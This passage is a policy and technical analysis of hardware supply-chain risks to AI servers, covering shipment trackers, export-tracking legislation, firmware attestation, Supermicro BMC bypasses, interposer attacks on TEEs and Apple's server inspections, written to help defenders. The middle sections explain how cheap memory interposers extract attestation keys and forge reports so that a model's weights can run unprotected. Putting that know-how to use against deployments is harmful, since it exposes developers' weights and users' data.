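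Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and Supermicro declined to discuss the subject. Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Dell's and Nvidia's statements could both be true even if the report is right, because agents can add a tracker after a server leaves the manufacturer. One source said agents sometimes tell a company that is not under investigation and get its consent, but can also act without its knowledge.

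Like Bloomberg's story about Supermicro boards, this account relies on anonymous sources, but it is easier to believe because the devices are ordinary and the tactic has a documented precedent. Reuters found a court decision describing how, in 1985, US customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate shipped by Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and installed a tracking device.

### How close this comes to interdiction

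The Houston officers took the same basic steps as the NSA did in the operations its 2010 newsletter describes, but for a different purpose and under a different legal authority, a warrant. Reuters' source said that export agents today sometimes have a judge's warrant and sometimes only administrative approval.

A tracker also gives its owner much less than an implant, because it reveals only where a server is. A tracker in the packaging doesn't alter the server at all. But anyone who can open a chassis to add a tracker has the time and access to add something else, and Dell's statement suggests that the manufacturer might never know. If the two sources described the 2024 shipment accurately, it is good evidence that someone can tamper with AI servers in transit, but not that anyone has put an implant in one.

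At least seven people other than the agencies' official spokesmen knew about the trackers, and some had seen them removed from the boxes. The trackers became known partly because the people handling the servers had a reason to search for them. An intelligence service that wanted an implant to work for years would presumably take more care to keep it secret.

### What smugglers found by looking

Two China-based resellers of export-controlled chips told Reuters they regularly checked diverted servers for trackers. In August 2025 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of two Chinese nationals on charges of illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. An affidavit filed with the complaint quotes a message that an alleged co-conspirator sent one of them about checking for a tracker in servers made by Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer, with Nvidia's H200 accelerators.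 It said "you must look for it carefully". The message shows that the sender expected trackers, but not that those servers contained any.

These smugglers did much of what SP 800-172 requires of contractors in its inspection requirement, 03.17.02E, and were probably more motivated. They knew what kind of object to look for and could go to prison if they missed one. A contractor that receives servers from a well-known integrator has no such warning, and its staff are under pressure to get the machines running.

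Nobody outside the government knows how well the smugglers' searches for trackers worked, because resellers could describe only the trackers that someone had found. Reuters reported in January 2025 that the United States had traced organized chip smuggling through Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but Reuters could not determine whether trackers had helped.

An inspection that finds a tracker may still miss an implant. The table compares a tracker in the packaging, a tracker inside the chassis, and a covert implant.

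| | Tracker in the packaging | Tracker inside the chassis | Covert implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector would see | A separate device, sometimes as large as a smartphone | A smaller separate device | A part that looks ordinary, or nothing at all if the change is in firmware |
| What the inspector has to do | Search the box and padding | Open the server and look | Compare the board with a reference sample and the firmware with the maker's values |
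| Result of checking only the case and serial number | Missed, unless someone notices it while unpacking | Missed | Missed |
| If nobody finds it | It usually leaves with the packaging | It stays in the server and may report its location | It stays in the server and may give access to its data |

A contractor could comply with 03.17.02E without ever searching the packaging, because the list of equipment to inspect may name only servers. NIST suggests a change in packaging as one sign to look for, but this helps only if the receiving staff look at the padding before they throw it away.

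Opening every server would probably expose most trackers inside the chassis, because a tracker has no function in the machine and an inspector can compare servers from the same order. But an implant on the board may look like a legitimate revision. An inspection report of "all units opened, no foreign devices found" is therefore fairly good evidence against trackers but weak evidence against implants, and 03.17.02E does not require the report to distinguish between them.

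The tracker cases also show a gap in notification agreements under 03.17.01E. A manufacturer that consents to agents placing a tracker in a customer's shipment may not regard a lawful tracker as a supply chain compromise, and it may have promised the agents to keep quiet. It would then not notify the buyer, and the provenance record it passes on would omit the tracker. This is unlikely to affect a developer that buys through ordinary channels, because the reported trackers went only into shipments under investigation.

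### China's question about the H20

In July 2025, the month before the tracker report, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips might contain "backdoors", hidden functions that would let someone access or control them remotely. Nvidia had designed the H20, an accelerator, for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The company strongly denied that the chips had backdoors.

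The tracker report made the regulator's question look more reasonable in one respect, because it described US agencies secretly adding devices to AI hardware. But the trackers were separate objects put into boxes and cases, so they are not evidence that Nvidia itself builds a remote control function into its chips.

Nvidia's denial is hard for outsiders to check. A hidden function would be in the chip's circuits or firmware, and probably in every H20, so comparing two of them would show no difference. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so buyers there also have no ordinary version from another market to compare it with. Crypto AG's customers had a similar problem with machines made for particular countries. On the other hand, Nvidia would risk its sales everywhere if someone found such a function, and Chinese specialists have the skill and motive to look. China also wants its companies to buy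 domestic accelerators, which gives its regulator a reason to raise doubts about foreign ones. Buyers can reasonably ask about the regulator's concern, but it does not establish that the H20 has a hidden function.

### US rules on where chips are

US lawmakers meanwhile proposed making location tracking an open condition of exporting accelerators. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to show that advanced AI chips sent abroad have not ended up in prohibited countries. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. The committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips, according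 to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

China has criticized the tracking proposal and describes US export controls as part of a campaign to suppress its rise.

#### What the bill would require

In June the bill's main sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the House's annual defense bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported accelerators. The department could accept:

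- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by software or firmware, using a trusted "landmark" server
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The third option, often called a ping, relies on the speed of light. A landmark server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the landmark were in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is. The chip can't seem closer as long as it signs its reply with a key that no other machine has, which prevents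 a nearby computer from answering for it.

A ping can show officials where a chip is, but not whether anyone has altered it. Suppose a foreign intelligence service diverts a pallet of servers for a day, adds implants and sends it on to the correct data center. The accelerators are switched off during the diversion, so they cannot reply to a ping. When the buyer turns them on, they reply from the right place and pass the check.

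The bill would still create something close to a provenance record, because it allows the Commerce Department to keep a list of each exported chip's location and current user. The list would start after export, so it would not cover manufacture. It would leave out chips in the United States, where the requirements do not apply. It would also omit ordinary processors and network switch chips, although the NSA's best-known interception involved network equipment.

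The bill mentions tampering, but mainly as a way to avoid tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March version, under which the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when checks fail, including when there is evidence of tampering. Under Huizenga's June version, the rule only "may include" that duty. In both versions the report would go to the government, and the duty doesn't require anyone to warn the buyer. Rehman, who describes herself as having no legal experience, objects that the audits are only "periodic". She argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, so that the people being inspected cannot move incriminating items off-site beforehand.

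Several clauses in the June text seem to address fears like those of the Chinese regulator. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a physical change to the chip for location checks, or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. Later assessments of stronger mechanisms would have to consider whether they might introduce new vulnerabilities. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced processor to verify its license before it could connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). This would be much closer to the remote control that China asked about, although it would be public.

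#### Industry's objections and Nvidia's own tool

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips.

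Industry's better argument may be about need and cost. Nvidia said in October that the diversion found so far was "insignificant" compared with the computing capacity China already has. Supporters reply that enforcement officials do not know where to look. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, told Reuters in 2025 that location checks would at least separate chips that are very likely not smuggled from those that deserve investigation. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the bill's cost to the government at about $12 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra employees at BIS. Their listed tasks are writing rules, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, so companies would probably do most of the checking.

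Nvidia has since adopted a form of tracking. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on each server that collects readings and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia has not specified when the rule takes effect or how it will verify location during audits.

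For an AI developer that rents servers from one of these companies, the tool is one more program on machines that may hold the developer's model weights. It only reads data and its code is public, so it is much easier to assess than a hidden device. The developer would still want to know what the program sends to Nvidia and who can change it.

Opinion in Congress moved quickly after press reports that US intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, of working for China. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the espionage allegations unfounded. Megaspeed, which US prosecutors are investigating over alleged smuggling, says it complies with export law. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the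 Chip Security Act in the final defense bill, people familiar with the matter told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Location verification was therefore likely to become a legal requirement, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

### Inspection on US territory

The US government has also had an overt way to gain physical access to exported accelerators, because Nvidia's February 2026 license for H200 sales to China required inspection in the United States first. The license followed President Trump's decision to allow such sales in return for 25% of the proceeds, which Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported in January.

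A Chinese buyer of those chips could know in advance that they would pass through the United States and ask for a record of the stop. The record could show when a crate arrived and left, but the buyer would have to trust the inspectors' account of what they did with it. There is no public evidence that anyone altered chips during these inspections. A careful buyer would still inspect the delivery because of the stop, just as a US contractor might if a foreign customs service had held a shipment for several days.

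That route now appears to be closed or nearly closed. Eastland reports that Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not require exported chips to pass through the United States, and its audits would take place at the buyer's site. Nvidia also plans to continue its own checks at customers' sites.

An American developer with a data center abroad might therefore have to let auditors into halls where its servers have already been inspected on arrival and are running. SP 800-172 lets the developer or its agency list such a visit as a reason for another inspection. If neither writes it into the blank in 03.17.02E, that requirement would not make anyone check the machines after the auditors leave.

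## What a server can prove about itself, and the memory interposers of 2025

An operator can sometimes recheck a server after an auditor's visit, a repair or a delivery without opening it. Many processors, accelerators and other devices can produce an attestation, a signed statement of their identity and the firmware they are running. The operator's software can request attestations from every machine in a data hall and compare them with the manufacturers' reference values. This finds altered firmware and some swapped parts, but not an added part that never identifies itself. In 2025 researchers also showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the processor's attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000.

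### How a device signs for its firmware

Attestation starts with a device's root of trust. Most makers keep their designs private. CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs, publishes one called Caliptra, which companies can build into their own chips. With Caliptra, and in outline with most similar designs, attestation works like this:

1. When the power comes on, a small processor inside the chip runs code that the maker fixed permanently in the silicon. Nobody can update this code, and nothing checks it.
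2. The fixed code checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and records its hash, which engineers call measuring it. Only then does that firmware start. It measures the piece after it, and so on until the device is running.
3. The chip derives a signing key from a random secret that is different in every unit, mixed with the hashes of the firmware.
4. Each key signs a certificate for the next key. The maker signed the certificate for the first one in the factory.
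5. A computer that wants to check the device sends it a random number. The device returns this number and its recorded hashes, signed with its last key. The random number shows that the reply is not a recording of an old one.
6. The checking computer follows the certificates back to the maker and compares the hashes with reference values, normally the maker's own for that firmware version.

Altered firmware could try to report the hash of the clean version. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the design's specification, prevents this through the way the chip derives its keys. At each stage the chip computes

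new secret = HMAC(old secret, hash of the next firmware)

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without knowing the secret. Before the next firmware starts, code that the chip has already measured derives the next signing key from the new secret. Altered firmware therefore never receives the clean version's key, and the certificate for the key it gets contains the altered firmware's hash. The chip also mixes in its security settings, which show whether someone has switched on debugging features that could expose customers' data.

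Secure boot may accept old firmware with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. Attestation would show which version is running, and the operator could reject it.

#### Who holds the secrets

| Secret | Who holds it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Device secret | The chip, and perhaps the factory equipment that supplied it | Impersonate that device |
| Key that signs device certificates | The chip maker, in security hardware connected to the production line | Certify fake devices as genuine |
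| Key that signs firmware | The firmware's maker | Sign malicious firmware that devices accept |
| Owner's firmware key, in designs that have one | The buyer or cloud company | Approve firmware for the owner's machines, though Caliptra also requires the maker's signature |
| Random value that the owner adds | The chip, once the owner has programmed it | Impersonate the device to its owner, if the thief also has the device secret |

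A Caliptra chip can generate its device secret itself, receive one from outside equipment, or combine the two. If the secret comes from outside, someone in the factory may be able to copy it. CHIPS Alliance leaves factory security to the manufacturer.

The random value from the owner limits the damage if someone copied the chip's factory secret before delivery. The owner programs the value into the chip on arrival, and from then on the chip derives its keys from both the value and the factory secret. A thief who has only the factory secret can no longer imitate the device. But the thief could still imitate it during enrollment, so the owner needs another way to confirm that the reply comes from the machine in the receiving area, such as a direct cable. The method also fails if someone reads the chip's memory after the owner has programmed it, for example while the machine is away for repair.

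CHIPS Alliance put its Caliptra root of trust inside the chip that it measures because a separate security chip on the board is vulnerable if the equipment is intercepted. An attacker with reasonable skill can defeat the separate chip by placing an interposer on its connection. Caliptra's threat model includes attackers who probe the chip's outer pins but excludes those who open the chip's package.

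### Which parts of an AI server can attest

| Part | Can it sign a report? |
|---|---|
| Main processor | Yes, in current Intel and AMD server models |
| Accelerator | Yes, in Nvidia's current data center models |
| BMC | Some can. Others only check a signature when they start |
| Drive | Some can |
| Network card | Depends on the model |
| Switch | Depends on the model. It has its own processor and firmware, so a maker can build in a root of trust |
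| Memory module, power supply | Usually not. Many give a model and serial number but have no key to sign with |
| Cable, connector, bare board, simple components | No |

Caliptra may eventually shorten the lower half of this table. CHIPS Alliance gives the highest priority to devices that handle customers' unencrypted data, and lists processors, GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives. The current version is also meant for BMCs, memory modules and power supplies. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, according to CHIPS Alliance's slide presentation *Caliptra* (2025). CHIPS Alliance also lists ASPEED and Nuvoton, which both make BMC chips, as contributors. NCC Group (2023) reviewed an early version and looked for ways around its firmware checks, among other things.

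There is less evidence that Caliptra is in service. ABI Research, a consultancy, writes that cloud companies are increasingly building it in. A company can belong to the project without using the design in a particular chip, so a buyer has to ask about each model.

#### Nvidia's accelerators

Nvidia's accelerators attest as part of confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs). In a TEE, the processor encrypts a customer's data in memory so that the company running the machine cannot read it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes this as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. A cloud company runs the chip, a firm such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

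The main processor supplies part of the evidence. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that the customer loads onto the server. The processor signs a report containing a hash of that virtual machine, and the customer traces the signature back to Intel or AMD. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) calls the two systems broadly analogous and reports that SEV-SNP is available on all three major cloud providers.

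*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia extends this protection to its accelerators. The accelerator starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connection to the processor. Servers with several accelerators also encrypt the links between them. The accelerator releases the session keys only after the customer has checked reports from both the processor and the accelerator and found them valid.

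A developer could therefore check a rented server before sending it any model weights. The two reports cover the virtual machine and the accelerator but contain little about the BMC, the network cards or the board that everything is mounted on.

### Checking a delivery against a signed inventory

Attestation covers a device's firmware. To check that a server contains the parts its maker installed, a buyer also needs a list of those parts that nobody could have changed in transit. NIST tested this procedure in its practice guide SP 1800-34. The guide's main volume, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), describes a prototype built with Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel, Seagate and others. The NSA contributed software.

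The guide illustrates the problem with an invented company whose staff hurry to install replacement servers from a reseller. They discover the counterfeit parts and malware only after the servers run 25% slower than the old ones and contact unfamiliar foreign addresses.

#### The procedure

At the factory, the maker records the computer's parts, with details such as models and serial numbers, and signs the list. This signed list, called a platform certificate, also identifies the computer's trusted platform module (TPM). Nobody can export the keys in this chip, so an attacker cannot use one machine's list for another.

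The buyer should connect a new machine only to an isolated network. An administrator then takes four steps:

1. Get the certificate from the machine itself or from the maker's website.
2. Check the maker's signature, and check that the certificate belongs to this machine.
3. Read the parts that are actually present and compare them with the list.
4. Enter the machine in the organization's inventory, if everything matches.

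Dell's version shows how the second and third steps work on a server. After assembling the server to the customer's order, Dell collects a list of its parts. The server's BMC creates a key, and Dell's factory signs the certificate. On arrival, the customer runs a Dell program that needs no network connection. It checks the signature, then challenges the BMC to prove that it holds the key. If either check fails, the program stops before examining the parts, because the list would be unreliable. Otherwise it compares the list with the parts it finds, reports any swapped or removed part as a mismatch, and logs the expected and detected parts.

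Intel stores the list separately from the machine. Server makers upload it to Intel, which signs it, and the customer downloads it by serial number. The list may include batch numbers and sourcing information, which would also help a contractor with the provenance and pedigree requirements in SP 800-172. Seagate's hard drives had their own keys. Each drive signed a reply to a fresh challenge, then reported hashes of its firmware, which the team compared with values from Seagate.

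The administrator also needs the maker's root certificate, which is used to check every other signature. Diamond and colleagues recommend getting it from the manufacturer. If the administrator took it from the delivered machine instead, an attacker who had opened the crate could have supplied a forged certificate and signatures to match.

#### What the NIST tests did not cover

Diamond and colleagues describe their tools as a proof of concept and warn that their analysis was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. Their tests therefore show that the procedure can run on ordinary laptops and servers, but not how often it would catch an intelligence service. They tested no accelerators or network switches.

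They also excluded anything that a customer cannot verify electronically, which includes an added part that never identifies itself to the computer.

Swapped parts are easier to detect. A TPM or a Seagate drive has a key and can prove which unit it is, but many other parts only report a serial number, which the program cannot verify. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence against a careless substitution, such as a repair shop fitting a used part, but weaker evidence against someone who has prepared the replacement to report the expected number.

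Repairs cause a different problem: after a technician replaces a memory module, the machine no longer matches the factory's list. The NIST team first solved this by creating a new certificate for the whole machine. Later they used a "delta" certificate, which lists only the changes. The owner generally signs it. Parts fail so often in a large cluster that staff would be signing these constantly. Anyone allowed to sign one could also approve a malicious part, so the owner would have to protect the signing key and check each delta certificate against a repair order.

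### Firmware checks that Supermicro had to fix three times

The software that checks firmware signatures can have flaws. In January 2025 Supermicro released a fix for a flaw that Nvidia's security researchers had found in the signature check on Supermicro's BMCs. Someone with administrative access to a BMC could install altered firmware that the BMC accepted as genuine. The altered firmware would survive a restart and could give an attacker lasting control of the BMC and the main operating system.

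The security firm Binarly then found a way around the fix. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported the bypass that September, along with a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. CISA listed no known exploitation of the flaws and rated their technical impact as "total" (MITRE, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, 2025; GCVE, *CVE-2025-7937*, 2025).

One of the affected boards, the X13SEM-F, had a BMC root of trust but still ran Binarly's altered firmware. At startup, the root of trust checked only the bootloader, the short program that loads the rest of the firmware, and Binarly had altered a later part. A buyer who saw "root of trust" in the documentation would have had no reason to suspect that it checked only the bootloader.

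Supermicro fixed both flaws, and Binarly defeated the new fixes too. Supermicro released a third round of patches in January 2026. More than a year after the first disclosure, Ivanov (2026) concluded in *Have you patched?* that these worked. However, he noted that Supermicro had not changed the keys it uses to sign firmware. He also noted that on the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already has full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them.

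Because of these flaws, an intercepted server could carry altered BMC firmware that a buyer relying on the BMC's own check would miss, though the flaws are not evidence that anyone has altered a Supermicro server. Reinstalling the firmware on arrival might not help, because software already on the BMC carries out the update and a compromised BMC could fake it.

To detect such a change, the buyer would need a measurement of all the BMC's firmware, taken by something the altered part could not influence. A root of trust that measured only the bootloader would not detect changes to the rest of the firmware.

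### The memory interposers of 2025

A server's memory modules plug into slots near the processor, and everything the processor stores in them crosses that connection. A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts the data before it leaves the processor. In 2025, two research teams published three attacks that used an interposer between the processor and the memory to obtain protected secrets despite the encryption.

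Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, attributes Battering RAM to KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue. It puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000. The WireTap team extended their work to newer memory in a third attack, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarize in *TEE.fail*. Intel's response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the affected Intel processors.

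| Attack | Memory type | Processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, AMD processors with SEV | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Keys that sign Intel attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

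Both DDR4 attacks concerned SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The WireTap researchers said that SGX and AMD's TEE, SEV, are both "easy to break using memory interposition", as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Battering RAM and TEE.fail both appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, according to the reference list in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

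Attacks on the memory connection were not new, but they had become much cheaper. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that someone watching the connection could learn which parts of memory a protected program used. Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work put the equipment for watching it at around $170,000, and that they built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts.

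#### What a stolen attestation key allows

Chuang and colleagues took the Intel key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date on security patches. With the key, they could sign a report stating that a program was running inside a TEE when it was not, and the report worked for any processor.

The attacker could therefore buy a genuine server of the same model and get a key from it that passes the same test, without touching the victim's server.

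On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted the signing keys of a program in a protected virtual machine, despite a newer feature meant to prevent earlier attacks of this sort. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

In another demonstration, they extracted the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain service, from one machine. All the participating machines had the same key, so this exposed the whole network. An AI developer that let every server decrypt the model weights with one shared key would run the same risk.

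#### What happened to accelerator attestation

The researchers did not report taking any key from an Nvidia accelerator. They didn't need one, because a customer checks the accelerator's report alongside the processor's, which the researchers could forge. They showed that they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications without TEE protection, one of them a front end for a language model, and both still passed Nvidia's attestation.

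This is the most damaging result for a developer that rents accelerators. The Nvidia report was genuine, and an accelerator somewhere was in confidential mode, but the customer's work was not running under that protection. An operator who did this with a developer's model could copy the weights from unprotected memory while the developer saw two valid reports.

SecurityWeek also described the extracted keys as a way to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. The weakness is in how customers combine the evidence, so newer accelerators would not necessarily remove it. Customers would also need proof that the accelerator and processor described in the two reports are in the same machine, and that the processor's key is still secret.

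#### The vendors' replies

Intel responded to TEE.fail on October 28, 2025, by repeating that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning it did not design SGX or TDX to resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, gives the same reason for planning no mitigations and cites an earlier technical paper on the limits of SEV-SNP.

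In fairness, both companies had disclosed this. They sell TEEs mainly to cloud companies that guard their own buildings, and the protection against a cloud company's software administrators still works. But Chuang and colleagues found services that used TEEs because their users did not trust whoever ran the machines. SP 800-172 also counts physical attack among the methods of the adversaries it addresses, so a contractor that has to meet the standard cannot treat interposers as out of scope just because Intel does.

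A fix for existing machines is unlikely. Server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same scrambled text, which leaks information. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot correct this with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks, but that Intel discontinued it partly because of its performance. The paper concludes that waiting for more robust hardware is not realistic as of 2026.

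#### How far this matters for intercepted servers

None of the three papers describes a hidden implant. TEE.fail used laboratory equipment attached to the server and control of its system software. An intelligence service that wanted to leave something similar inside a delivered server would have to make it small and reliable, and find a way to get information out of it. The papers are better evidence that an operator can cheat a tenant than that someone could tamper with a shipment this way.

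The stolen keys are a more direct problem for a buyer, because an attacker could use one to make an altered machine appear trustworthy. Chuang and colleagues describe two defenses that some services have begun to adopt. One is to verify that a processor is in a known, secure data center. The stricter one is to accept reports only from processors on a list.

A contractor that owns its servers can keep such a list fairly easily by recording each processor's identity when it inspects the delivery. It can then reject reports from any other processor, even if Intel's signature is valid. This stops an attacker from using a key extracted from their own server, but not one extracted from the contractor's server before it arrived.

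Physical protection is not always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors derive their attestation keys. A contractor that still has those processors should probably stop relying on their attestations and move its most sensitive work to newer processors.

### What this means for requirement 03.14.01E

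SP 800-172's requirement 03.14.01E calls for tools that detect unauthorized changes. Attestation would be a much better tool for this than an ordinary program that compares files. A NIST publication by Diamond and colleagues already maps its attestation procedure to SI-7, the control from which 03.14.01E comes.

A passing attestation means known chips are running known firmware. The table shows how well attestation would detect changes made before delivery, assuming the contractor has the maker's list of parts and reference values.

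| Change | Signed inventory | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Altered accelerator firmware | Probably missed | Caught |
| Altered BMC firmware | Probably missed | Caught, if the root of trust measures all of it |
| Old firmware with a known flaw | Caught, if the list includes versions | Caught, if the contractor rejects old versions |
| One part swapped for another | Caught, unless the new part gives the old serial number | Caught, if the original part had a key |
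| Part removed | Caught | Caught, if the contractor expects a report from it |
| Part added that does not identify itself | Missed | Missed |
| Memory interposer | Missed | Missed, and it may expose the keys |
| Change to a chip's circuits | Missed | Missed |
| Firmware altered before the maker recorded its values | Missed | Missed |

The first five rows include the changes that would be easiest for an interceptor to make. The NSA's catalog consisted mostly of firmware and software tools, and a contractor that could have attested its firewalls in 2010 would have had a real chance of finding them. Catching such changes would push an interceptor toward added parts, which cost more to build.

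A contractor that follows NIST's examples would attest only the processor's startup firmware. The blank in NIST's requirement should instead name the firmware of every device that can attest, including BMCs, accelerators and network cards. For each device that cannot attest, the contractor should record how else it checks the firmware. Suppliers should also have to state how much of the firmware their root of trust measures. Supermicro's customers would have needed to know this.

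The reference values should come from the maker by a route that does not pass through the delivered machine. If the maker does not publish values for a version, the contractor can at least compare the machines in an order with one another. A separate computer should make the comparison, because a compromised server could report that it had passed.

In the requirement's other blank, the agency states what to do when a check fails. In a sentence or two, it can say that if a newly delivered server fails, the contractor should disconnect it, leave its firmware as it is, ask the maker to explain the difference, and check the rest of the shipment. Reinstalling the firmware and putting the server back to work would be reasonable if the machine had failed halfway through an update, but on a new delivery it could destroy the only evidence of an interception.

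Requirement 03.14.01E does not mention hardware, so it does not require anyone to look for an added part, a memory interposer or a changed circuit. A memory interposer should be the easiest of these to find, because in the published attacks it sat between a memory module and its slot, where an inspector who knew to look could see it without a microscope. A contractor that already opens its servers under the inspection requirement, 03.17.02E, could add the memory slots to its checklist with little extra work.

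## Inspecting boards and chips: Apple's AI servers and a laboratory test

Opening a server may be enough to find a memory interposer, but a small extra part on a board or a change inside a chip is much harder to find. Apple has published an outline of how it inspects the AI servers it designs. Researchers in Germany and Belgium have measured how well a laboratory can find changes inside chips, although the chips they tested were older and far simpler than today's accelerators.

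### Apple's checks, in order

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. Apple introduced it in 2024 on servers with its own processors. Those servers have to work on unencrypted personal requests, and Apple planned for a skilled attacker who gets physical access to a machine. The company's announcement, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, describes the hardware checks in this order:

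1. During manufacture, Apple makes an inventory of the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. Apple seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors them.
4. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys. These keys depend on an identifier unique to that server's processor.
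5. A user's device checks the certificate and sends nothing to a server that lacks a valid one.

The last two steps enforce the others, because iPhones will not send requests to an Apple server that has not passed the checks, even if it is installed and powered on. Under SP 800-172's inspection requirement, by contrast, a contractor that skips an inspection still has a working server.

Apple describes the steps without reporting what they have caught. The table gives what each would probably catch and miss.

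| Step | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A missing part or an obvious substitute | A substitute that gives the expected model and serial number |
| Imaging | A part that someone added to the board before the picture, if Apple compares the picture with its design | A change inside a chip, or one made after the picture |
| Seal and tamper switch | Someone who opens the server in transit | Tampering before the seal went on |
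| Checks on arrival | A difference between the delivered server and its factory record | Anything that was already in the factory record |
| Several teams and an observer | An employee who falsifies a result | A mistake that all of them share |
| Certificate | A server that skipped the checks, or a lookalike with a different processor | A server that passed with an implant in it |

The images are the most useful part of the scheme for detecting interdiction. Apple can compare a board with an image of the same board taken before it left the factory, whereas a buyer who has only a reference sample must work out whether each difference is an ordinary revision. If the board has a part that isn't in its factory image, a design revision can't explain it. Someone opened the server to repair it or tamper with it, and Apple should have a record of any repair.

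That comparison requires someone to open the server on arrival and photograph it again. Apple calls the arrival checks "extensive revalidation" but does not specify whether staff open every machine, open a sample, or rely on the seal, the switch and electronic checks. If staff leave sealed servers closed, the pictures would help them investigate a suspicious machine, but they would rely mostly on the seal and switch to detect an interception. Apple also does not explain in the announcement what the switch does when it trips.

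### Why Apple also limits what one altered server can learn

Apple intends these checks to make a large hardware attack too expensive and too likely to be discovered, and it accepts that they might miss a small, sophisticated one. Its second defense, which it calls target diffusion, stops an attacker who controls a few servers from choosing whose data those servers receive.

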